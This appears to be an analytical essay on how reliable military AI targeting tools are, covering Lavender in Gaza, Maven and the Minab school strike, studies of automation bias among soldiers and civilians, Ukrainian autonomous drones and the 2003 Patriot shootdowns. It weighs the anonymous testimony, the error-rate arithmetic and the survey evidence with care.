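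These features are weak evidence because bombing forces people to change address and families pass phones around. The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, or men who happened to have a militant's name or old phone. One source said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data, which would have made the software more likely to mark people who were not militants.

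Someone also had to choose the score at which a person counted as a target. Lowering this threshold adds more civilians to the list, along with militants for whom the evidence is weaker. The length of the list depended on the threshold, and peaked at about 37,000 names.

In earlier wars, according to Abraham, the army put only a few dozen senior militants on such lists, and officers went through a long process to confirm each man's role and home. After 7 October it extended the practice to junior militants. Analysts could no longer investigate everyone by hand, and Lavender supplied the names. The Conversation describes another program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a man on the list returned home, often to his family.

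About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints, one officer says the staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. This check could catch women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not male civilians.

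One officer told Abraham that the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error, including attacks on the wrong people, because a junior militant wasn't worth much staff time and the war left no time to investigate every target. Demand for targets was also intense. "They were always pressuring us," said an intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews.

One officer said that soldiers often trusted the software more than the judgement of colleagues grieving after 7 October, according to The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets*.

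### What a 10 percent error rate implies

If 10 percent of the names were wrong across the whole list of 37,000, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) and reports in other outlets repeat the error rate and the size of the list, but they don't independently confirm them, because both figures come from the same few officers.

If the staff checked 300 names and found 10 percent wrong, sampling error alone means the true error rate could plausibly have been between about 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

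A more serious problem is that the staff may have checked a different list from the one the army later used. They drew the sample early in the war, and the threshold changed afterwards. Suppose the army began with 20,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong, and then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 more, 25 percent of them wrong. Lavender would have wrongly marked 2,000 + 4,250 = 6,250 people, or 17 percent of the list. These numbers are invented, but people with lower scores are generally less likely to be militants, so an error rate measured on a short list will usually be too low for a longer one.

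The rate also depends on what the staff counted as a mistake. They reportedly checked whether a person had links to Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed many civilians, so some people with such links may not have been lawful targets. However, the 20-second review may have removed a few mistakes before anyone was bombed.

Targeting software can seem far more accurate when its errors are counted as a share of all civilians rather than as a share of the names on its list. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the nearly 2.3 million people who weren't militants, it misidentified only about one civilian in 600. But civilians vastly outnumber militants, so even this low rate fills a tenth of the list with civilians. An error rate for targeting software is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which share it refers to.

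The figure of 3,700 is not a death toll, because the army didn't strike everyone on the list and its strikes also killed people who weren't on it. The officers told Abraham that early in the war the army allowed a strike on a junior militant even if it expected the strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Suppose the army made 100 strikes, each aimed at one marked man, and each killed five bystanders. If ten of the marked men were not militants, the strikes killed 510 civilians. Perfect software would have prevented ten of the strikes and 60 of those deaths. The other 450 would have resulted from the decision to bomb militants at home. Officers who had already accepted that decision had less reason to worry about the software's mistakes.

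The next table shows how long it would take to review 37,000 names.

| Time per name | Total working time | With 100 analysts working 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | Less than 3 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | About 31 days |

If an hour of review per person caught every mistake, it would take an average of ten hours to spare each wrongly marked person. Reviewers would miss some mistakes, so the real figure would be higher, and Arabic-speaking analysts are scarce in a war. Still, a proper review seems possible for a large intelligence service, though it would have taken some weeks and a lot of staff. The army reportedly didn't think junior militants were worth that effort.

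### The denial and the limits of anonymous testimony

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), and denied that the database is a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. The IDF also said on its website that its regulations don't allow any technology to replace humans in identifying targets.

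| Question | The six officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender produce? | Lists of people to strike | Information about militants, for analysts |
| Who identifies a target? | In practice, often the software | An analyst, with an authorised officer's approval |
| How closely does anyone check? | For about 20 seconds, often only to confirm that the target is male | An analyst examines each target independently |
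| How often is it wrong? | About 10 percent of a sample | No figure |

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still given the approval the rules require. But if officers often checked only the target's sex, the two accounts can't both be right about the independent examination. Opinio Juris also observes that the IDF doesn't seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

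Testimony like this is good evidence about procedures, but much weaker evidence about how common they were or how often the system erred. The officers described what they and their colleagues had done, and some of it reflected badly on themselves, so they had little obvious reason to invent it. But six people can't establish how typical 20-second reviews were across an army, and the 10 percent error rate comes from their account of an unpublished internal check. As Fortune (2024) pointed out, the sources are unnamed, so outsiders can't verify what they said. Some may have had grievances, and officers who were content with the system had less reason to talk to a journalist.

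RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly says that nobody can fully judge these claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Its author had earlier argued that Habsora, an Israeli program that marks buildings, had only a limited role in targeting, but admits that the reports on Lavender challenged many such assumptions. The paper concludes that Israel used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. That seems right, since even the military's defence is about who approves targets and gives no evidence that the software made targeting more accurate.

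### Maven and the strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. They had struck 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Nobody has published an error rate for Maven in this war.

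On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It was the war's deadliest reported strike as of June 2026, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

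President Trump said in March that he believed Iran itself had hit the school. But *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) was already reporting an early Pentagon finding that a US "targeting error" was to blame. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. The table separates their claims from what others have been able to check.

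| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Central Command's own commander | Established |
| About 120 children died | A local prosecutor and UN investigators | Established, within a few deaths |
| The building was recognisably a school | Satellite images, the school's website, Google Maps | Established |
| US databases still listed it as a military site | Unnamed officials, consistent with the early finding of a targeting error | Probable |
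| An analyst's warning never reached the planners | Unnamed officials | Alleged |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault | Alleged |

The intelligence was years out of date. By 2017, the school apparently had its own entrances and was walled off from the military base next door. A satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. But US databases kept listing the compound as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

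According to Torpey's summary, one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the notes, so this account differs slightly from some press reports, which say that the military ignored warnings.

The officials said staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a first-day target. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, although it is unclear why. The mistake seems to have started in a database that people maintained, and the software passed it on. A planner without Maven might have chosen the same site, but would have had more time to check a map.

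Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may be true in the sense that Maven worked as designed. But if officers wrongly believed Maven checked the data, that misunderstanding could contribute to a strike even if the code had no bug. After the attack, Palantir added features that check for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies.

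O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. Lawmakers had demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That same week, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited sources who said leaders had not ordered a standard review of the intelligence. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon finished its report without that review, which would make the report less useful. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the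 earliest.

UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. They rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). By their account, the error was in target selection, since the missiles struck the building that the planners had chosen. They also thought the United States had known of a "substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the United States didn't answer the investigators' three letters.

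The Minab strike is weaker evidence than Lavender that armies knowingly accept error. Israeli officers said the army had measured Lavender's error rate and decided to use it anyway. Nobody has shown that American commanders had such a figure, or that anyone who approved the strike knew the building was a school. The commanders reportedly accepted a process that left very little time to check targets.

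### Speed

Both armies wanted targets quickly. Cooper said in March that AI tools let commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies technology and conflict at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

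The course of the war partly supports his view. Axios reported that by July Cooper was telling Washington that US forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. An army that counts each destroyed target as progress can overestimate V, the value of success in the decision rule pV − c − qH, and therefore accept more errors than it should.

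Speed matters against some targets, such as a mobile missile launcher that can be gone in an hour or a commander who may leave a meeting. But the compound in Minab had been in the same place for years. If it had been a base, its occupants might have fled after the first strikes, which would justify attacking it early in the war, but not without checking it first. A few minutes on Google Maps might have been enough to check this compound, and 100 analysts could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in about ten hours.

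Similarly, the army has to act quickly once a man on Lavender's list comes home, but analysts can investigate whether he is a militant days earlier. Both armies could therefore have checked targets more carefully without missing many fleeting ones, though they would have needed more analysts or shorter lists.

### Harm to other people

When Lavender marked the wrong man, he and his family bore nearly all the harm. The army lost only the price of a bomb, and officers told Abraham that the army preferred cheap unguided bombs for junior militants. If one strike in ten had hit Israeli soldiers instead, the army would surely have stopped using the list within days.

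The American military had also cut the staff who worked to reduce civilian casualties. According to Torpey, these teams had shrunk by about 90 percent across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian protection features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". Palantir added checks to Maven within seven months of the strike, which supports his claim. Technical difficulty was probably not why Maven lacked them before.

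Those changes also suggest that users eventually bear some of the harm. More than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary what role AI had played, and the UN accused the United States of a war crime. In Gaza, Abraham's sources said, the army stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure. But these consequences came after the deaths, and they depended on outsiders finding out what had happened.

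Even a user who would suffer from a mistake may fail to check. In another case Torpey describes, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot that made up a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. Automation bias might explain that error, but indifference to foreigners can't, because a clash with China could have been disastrous for the United States.

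### Whether people would have done better

In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, without using AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Lewis says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can make the same mistake faster.

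The Vincennes incident shows that human error can be as deadly as the strike on Minab, but it does not provide an error rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many other aircraft American crews had correctly left alone. Abraham describes the older, slower way of compiling Israeli target lists but does not say how often those lists were wrong, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for any list that analysts made by hand. Lavender may therefore have been no less accurate per name than tired officers working under the same pressure, and some of its users evidently thought so.

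A fair comparison would give reviewers a mix of names from analysts and from the software, without telling them which were which. The Israeli sample was at best half of that test, because it covered only the software's names. From it, the army could know that about one name in ten was wrong, but not whether the software had made its targeting better or worse.

The number of people wrongly marked depends on the length of the list as well as its accuracy. If analysts working by hand had listed 50 people and got 20 percent of them wrong, they would have wrongly marked ten. Lavender made a list of 37,000 possible, so even at half that error rate it would have wrongly marked 3,700.

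## Experiments and surveys on trust in fallible military AI

Some Israeli soldiers reportedly trusted Lavender more than they trusted grieving colleagues, but testimony can't show whether they would have approved a human analyst's list just as quickly. Researchers can test this by giving similar people the same advice and changing only its apparent source. They look for two opposite mistakes. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output too readily, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

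Until recently, few researchers had tested trust in AI in a military setting. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 articles from 2013 to 2023 on trust in autonomous weapons and related systems. They classed only three as surveys, and one of those was about malware.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants compared each aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

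In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Trust in AI was highest among people who knew a moderate amount about it. Horowitz and Kahn measured this knowledge with a short quiz and questions about people's experience. People with middling scores changed their answer in 25 percent of rounds with AI advice, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know more recognise its limits.

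The differences are modest, though, and knowledge was not randomly assigned, so another trait could explain them. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the results at the top of the scale come from few people.

Changing an answer after AI advice can be reasonable. Participants got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing should often listen to a well-tested adviser. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every round wrong.

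Participants followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested AI, but they followed an AI still in training more than a human still in training.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time, while civilians did so 18.2 percent of the time. These figures adjust for practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

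Some wrong advice matched a wrong answer the participant had already given, so there was nothing to change. If participants were as accurate as they had been during practice (77 percent for cadets, 52 percent for civilians), then when wrong advice contradicted their answer, cadets gave in roughly one time in nine and civilians about one time in three.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

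Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44 to 45 percent of rounds, but this figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or about 520 rounds in total. Their rejection rate is based on 516 rounds, so it seems to include almost every round with advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice. The result for wrong advice is more trustworthy, because anyone who followed wrong advice changed a right answer to a wrong one.

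### Advice that people can't check

People deferred to the advice far more often when they had no way to check it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people from a university and one online with 423 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

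After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had told them that it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second, which was run online. In those rounds, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent, worse than chance, in the second. People changed their minds about as often when the robot was a talking humanoid (68 percent) as when it was a plain machine that showed its opinion as text (65 percent).

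Participants' beliefs about the robot help explain this behaviour. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time and thinks the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the person would be right and the robot wrong in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent of rounds, and the reverse would be true in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent. The robot would then be right in 24 out of 38 disagreements, or 63 percent, so the person should switch. But if the robot is right only half the time, those shares become 35 and 15 percent, and it is right in only 30 percent of disagreements.

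Participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They overestimated its ability and had little chance to find out, because nobody told them after each round whether they or the robot had been right.

The experiments had no human adviser, so they don't show that people defer more to a machine than to a person. The participants were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. But the participants, like people reviewing a list of suspected militants, got no feedback.

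### Cadets with a robot teammate

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets did command exercises over three months with an assistant that helped gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). The assistant first advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant killing more civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant.

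Some cadets who worked with the robot said they distrusted it on moral questions. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the cadets with the robot shifted about as often overall as those with a human adviser. The sample is too small to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive, since the true difference could plausibly be 25 percentage points in either direction.

When the robot assistant then advised the cadets to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 who had shifted changed their choice again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. The experiment had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the experimenters asked again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the experiment measures the assistant's influence but can't show whether the cadets trusted it too much.

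### Public opposition and error rates

Surveys that ask about autonomous weapons in general usually find that most people oppose them. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka surveyed 999 Americans in June 2022 to examine how much of this opposition depends on error rates. Participants read about a UN-backed force preparing to attack a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could use a drone whose pilot would choose the targets or an autonomous drone that would choose them itself. The experimenters varied what they told participants about each drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

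| What participants learned about the risk | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones have the same risk | About 13% |
| The piloted drone's risk is modestly higher | About 60% |
| The piloted drone's risk is much higher | About 65% |

The last three shares are calculated from the reported odds ratios. The largest change came when the autonomous drone went from equally error-prone to slightly less error-prone, which multiplied the odds of preferring it by about ten. A larger advantage had no clear further effect.

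In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55 percent of the time and the piloted drone 37 percent. People who refuse the autonomous drone because they expect it to kill more civilians aren't, strictly speaking, showing algorithm aversion, since they have no evidence that it is better. But most participants still preferred the piloted drone when the risks were equal, so beliefs about errors can't explain all the opposition.

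Telling participants that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference. Participants who were more concerned about human dignity were more likely to oppose autonomous drones, but participants largely set that concern aside when the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians.

Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* Information about the risk of error affected people similarly in all four countries, and it didn't matter whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Support for using autonomous weapons was highest in China.

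These results support the reliability forecast only conditionally. Many people reject a weapon that they think makes more mistakes than the available alternative, but they don't demand that it be reliable. Even a drone that often hit civilians could win majority support if people knew that the piloted one was slightly worse. In a real war, the public rarely knows these error rates and may have to rely on an army or a manufacturer that wants the weapon approved.

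### What senior officers say they trust

In an October 2023 experiment, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed a small sample of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to real decisions (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Most were aged 36 to 55. He notes in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that earlier research on Australian and Korean soldiers was more descriptive than experimental, so it couldn't establish what caused soldiers to trust a system.

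Each officer rated their trust in each of nine imaginary AI systems that the US Army was using in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of each system, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians who died. He converted the ratings from a five-point scale to a range from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Change in the system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
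| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Highest precision instead of lowest | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Gathering intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, about 1.2 points on the original scale. Whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did its adoption by adversaries such as China. This is some evidence against the idea that officers trust a system more because a rival has it, although they might still feel pressure to use one they don't trust.

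Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI. But their average trust was 0.59 both for fully autonomous systems and for the least precise systems, slightly above the neutral point of 0.5. Average trust fell below neutral, to 0.47, only at the highest number of civilian deaths. So these officers had less trust in less precise systems, but they didn't reject them outright.

Officers in the survey were also told how many civilians had died. A commander who approves a real strike has at best an estimate, which will be too low if the software has wrongly marked a civilian as a militant. An officer could therefore care a lot about civilian deaths and still trust a system that causes many of them.

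### Why both mistakes occur

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can coexist because they tend to arise at different moments. A person reviewing one output has an uncertain opinion of their own and a definite answer from the machine, and needs confidence to reject that answer. Holbrook's participants who kept their initial answers had rated their confidence in them at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who switched to the machine's.

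Someone deciding whether to buy or permit a system imagines the mistakes it might make, rather than looking at a particular output, and compares the system with a human whose abilities they think they understand. Rosendorf's participants did this when they chose between two drones they had never seen in action.

In an army, ministers and generals usually decide whether to adopt targeting software, and analysts then review its output. Sceptical generals can reject a system, but once they have approved it, their scepticism does little to stop a tired analyst from accepting a wrong name from the software. A ministry may also order guided drones that some of its soldiers consider unready.

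In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that American officers can approve AI-enhanced military technologies without trusting them, which he considers a serious problem. Distrust is therefore a weaker barrier to deployment than it seems, because an officer may be under orders to use a system or have no better option.

Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems wrongly identified friendly aircraft, causing three deaths. Human and machine failures both contributed, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. In the Vincennes disaster of 1988, Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but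 the crew rejected its output.

A machine's record also affects how closely people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Frequent visible failures can keep users alert, so a system that is nearly always right may receive less scrutiny than a plainly bad one. This supports the reliability forecast for crude systems but weakens it for the capable systems that Carlsmith worries about.

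### From surveys to war

A survey answer given in peacetime is weak evidence of what a person will do in combat. Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and wrong answers killed no one. The West Point cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey and earned a little course credit for it. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Stress could make soldiers rely more on a machine, but it could also make them ignore a correct warning, as the crew of the Vincennes apparently did.

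Armies can also accept less accuracy than people say they want. One officer in Lushenko's research wanted more than 95 percent accuracy from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". The Israeli army reportedly accepted about 90 percent from Lavender, with a human review that could take 20 seconds. The comparison is loose because the officer was American and Israeli officers formally approved each target.

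Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds for those reviews was likely incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the commanders' decision was the main cause of the wrongful strikes, and automation bias among analysts mattered less. Abraham's sources describe both a deliberate decision to accept errors and hurried approval of individual names, so both explanations may be partly true.

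Training might reduce errors by analysts who trust software too much, and the West Point results are encouraging about this. But training won't help if an analyst's orders are to accept the list. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that an army's procedures can require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if they have no such bias themselves.

An army could measure how well its analysts check targets during a real war by secretly adding names it knows are wrong to their lists, blocking any strike on those names, and recording what share the analysts approve. If it labelled some of these names as coming from software and others as coming from a colleague, comparing the approval rates would show whether the analysts trusted the software more.

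## Cases where poor reliability delayed, restricted or stopped use

Some armies have held back or abandoned weapons that failed too often, and one AI company refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. These cases are the best evidence for the reliability forecast, but only if unreliability was the reason for the restraint. How much they support it also depends on how long the restraint lasted.

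### Full autonomy in Ukraine

Dozens of Ukrainian units use terminal guidance, but drones that choose their own targets have spread much more slowly. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described several technical faults that had held AI drones back. One Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 of weak guidance algorithms. Another, after testing drones with machine vision for almost two years, said the drones had trouble following moving targets and that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. The Ukrainian and Russian armies both turned to fibre-optic drones instead.

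Those faults affected even terminal guidance, which is simpler than full autonomy, but developers seem to have fixed some of them quickly. By October 2025, The Fourth Law's module was steering drones over the final 500 metres. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, a summary of a Kyiv Independent investigation, describes such targeting as fairly standard on Ukrainian FPV drones by then.

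Full autonomy was much further off. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said one-off demonstrations were already feasible but mass deployment was "nowhere in sight". Bondar, the CSIS researcher, said software could tell a tank from a person, but nobody had trained it to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen interviews. In the article, a Ukrainian drone developer with the call sign Walrus said in April 2026 that both sides were already capable of full autonomy but did not use it widely. He expected adoption to increase within 18 months. Another developer, Jack, said that weapons that search, identify, decide and attack unsupervised are "extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that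 in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that pilots could see.

Three months later, an apparently autonomous Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. In late October, full autonomy was still limited in Ukraine. Poor reliability therefore helped delay mass use for at least 16 months after the June 2025 assessment, but it didn't prevent trials in combat. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was reportedly already launching 30 to 50 drones a day that selected their own targets in June 2025, in test groups of two to six. That is 900 to 1,500 drones a month, a lot for trials but very few by the standards of this war.

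### Unreliability and other causes

Developers and analysts give several reasons for the delay, and only some of them are about reliability.

| Cause | Evidence | Is it about reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition errors | Software misses vehicles that pilots can see | Yes |
| Small onboard computers | A drone has to carry its own computer, because jamming cuts it off from data centres | Partly: smaller models make more mistakes |
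| Cost | Each attack destroys the camera and processor | Partly: cheap cameras give the software less to work with |
| Lack of money and engineers | Ukraine has been short of investment, computing power and AI specialists | No, but the shortage slows improvement |
| Policy | Ukraine doesn't let long-range drones choose their own targets | Partly: the drones fly over civilians |

Hardware, cost and reliability are hard to separate. Jack says that locking on often depends on how many pixels the target fills, so a better camera would make a drone more reliable. But good thermal cameras are expensive, and an FPV drone usually flies only once. A faster processor adds weight and uses more power, which leaves less room for explosives or reduces the range. Developers could probably build a much more reliable autonomous drone than any army would want to buy by the thousand. If so, cheaper chips and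 cameras would allow wider use without commanders having to tolerate more errors.

An enemy can also make recognition software less reliable. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, Russia repainted aircraft and put tyres on them to confuse the software. Snow can have a similar effect if the developers didn't train the software on winter footage. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, says that its model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty. But that figure is the model's own confidence score, and the model may be right less often than that, especially against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

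Some Ukrainians and Russians also worry that autonomous drones would attack their own side. Suppose a Ukrainian drone recognises 80 percent of Russian vehicles and mistakes 5 percent of Ukrainian vehicles for Russian ones. If it searched an area near the front line with 40 Ukrainian vehicles and 10 Russian ones, it would target eight Russian vehicles and two Ukrainian ones, so one in five of its targets would be friendly. Far behind Russian lines it would find no Ukrainian vehicles, although it could still mistake a civilian's van for an army lorry.

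An army that cares mainly about its own soldiers would therefore use autonomous drones first where it has no troops. Russia's choice of petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia as targets fits this prediction, since no Russian troops were near them.

Ukraine forbids its long-range drones to choose targets because they spend so much time over Russian cities and other civilian areas, according to DroneXL. Mistakes there would not endanger Ukrainian soldiers. Ukraine may also want to avoid losing Western support, but it has accepted a military disadvantage partly to protect Russian civilians. Few other cases show an army doing this.

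### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two allied aircraft in friendly-fire accidents. It destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The criteria for that class were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were defending themselves.

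The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes the second accident in *Army of None* (2018). Crews were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution, but the software was still set to fire automatically. When it displayed an incoming missile that didn't exist, an officer ordered crews to make the launchers ready. She meant only to prepare them, but Patriot fired and hit the F/A-18.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised the largely automatic way crews operated Patriot and the training that taught them to trust its software. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which people might react too slowly. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot batteries monitoring them, even a very small error rate was likely to result in a death.

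Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, which is a very low error rate. But it engaged only nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so two of the 11 real objects it engaged were friendly aircraft. Lavender's error rate also depended on what its errors were measured against.

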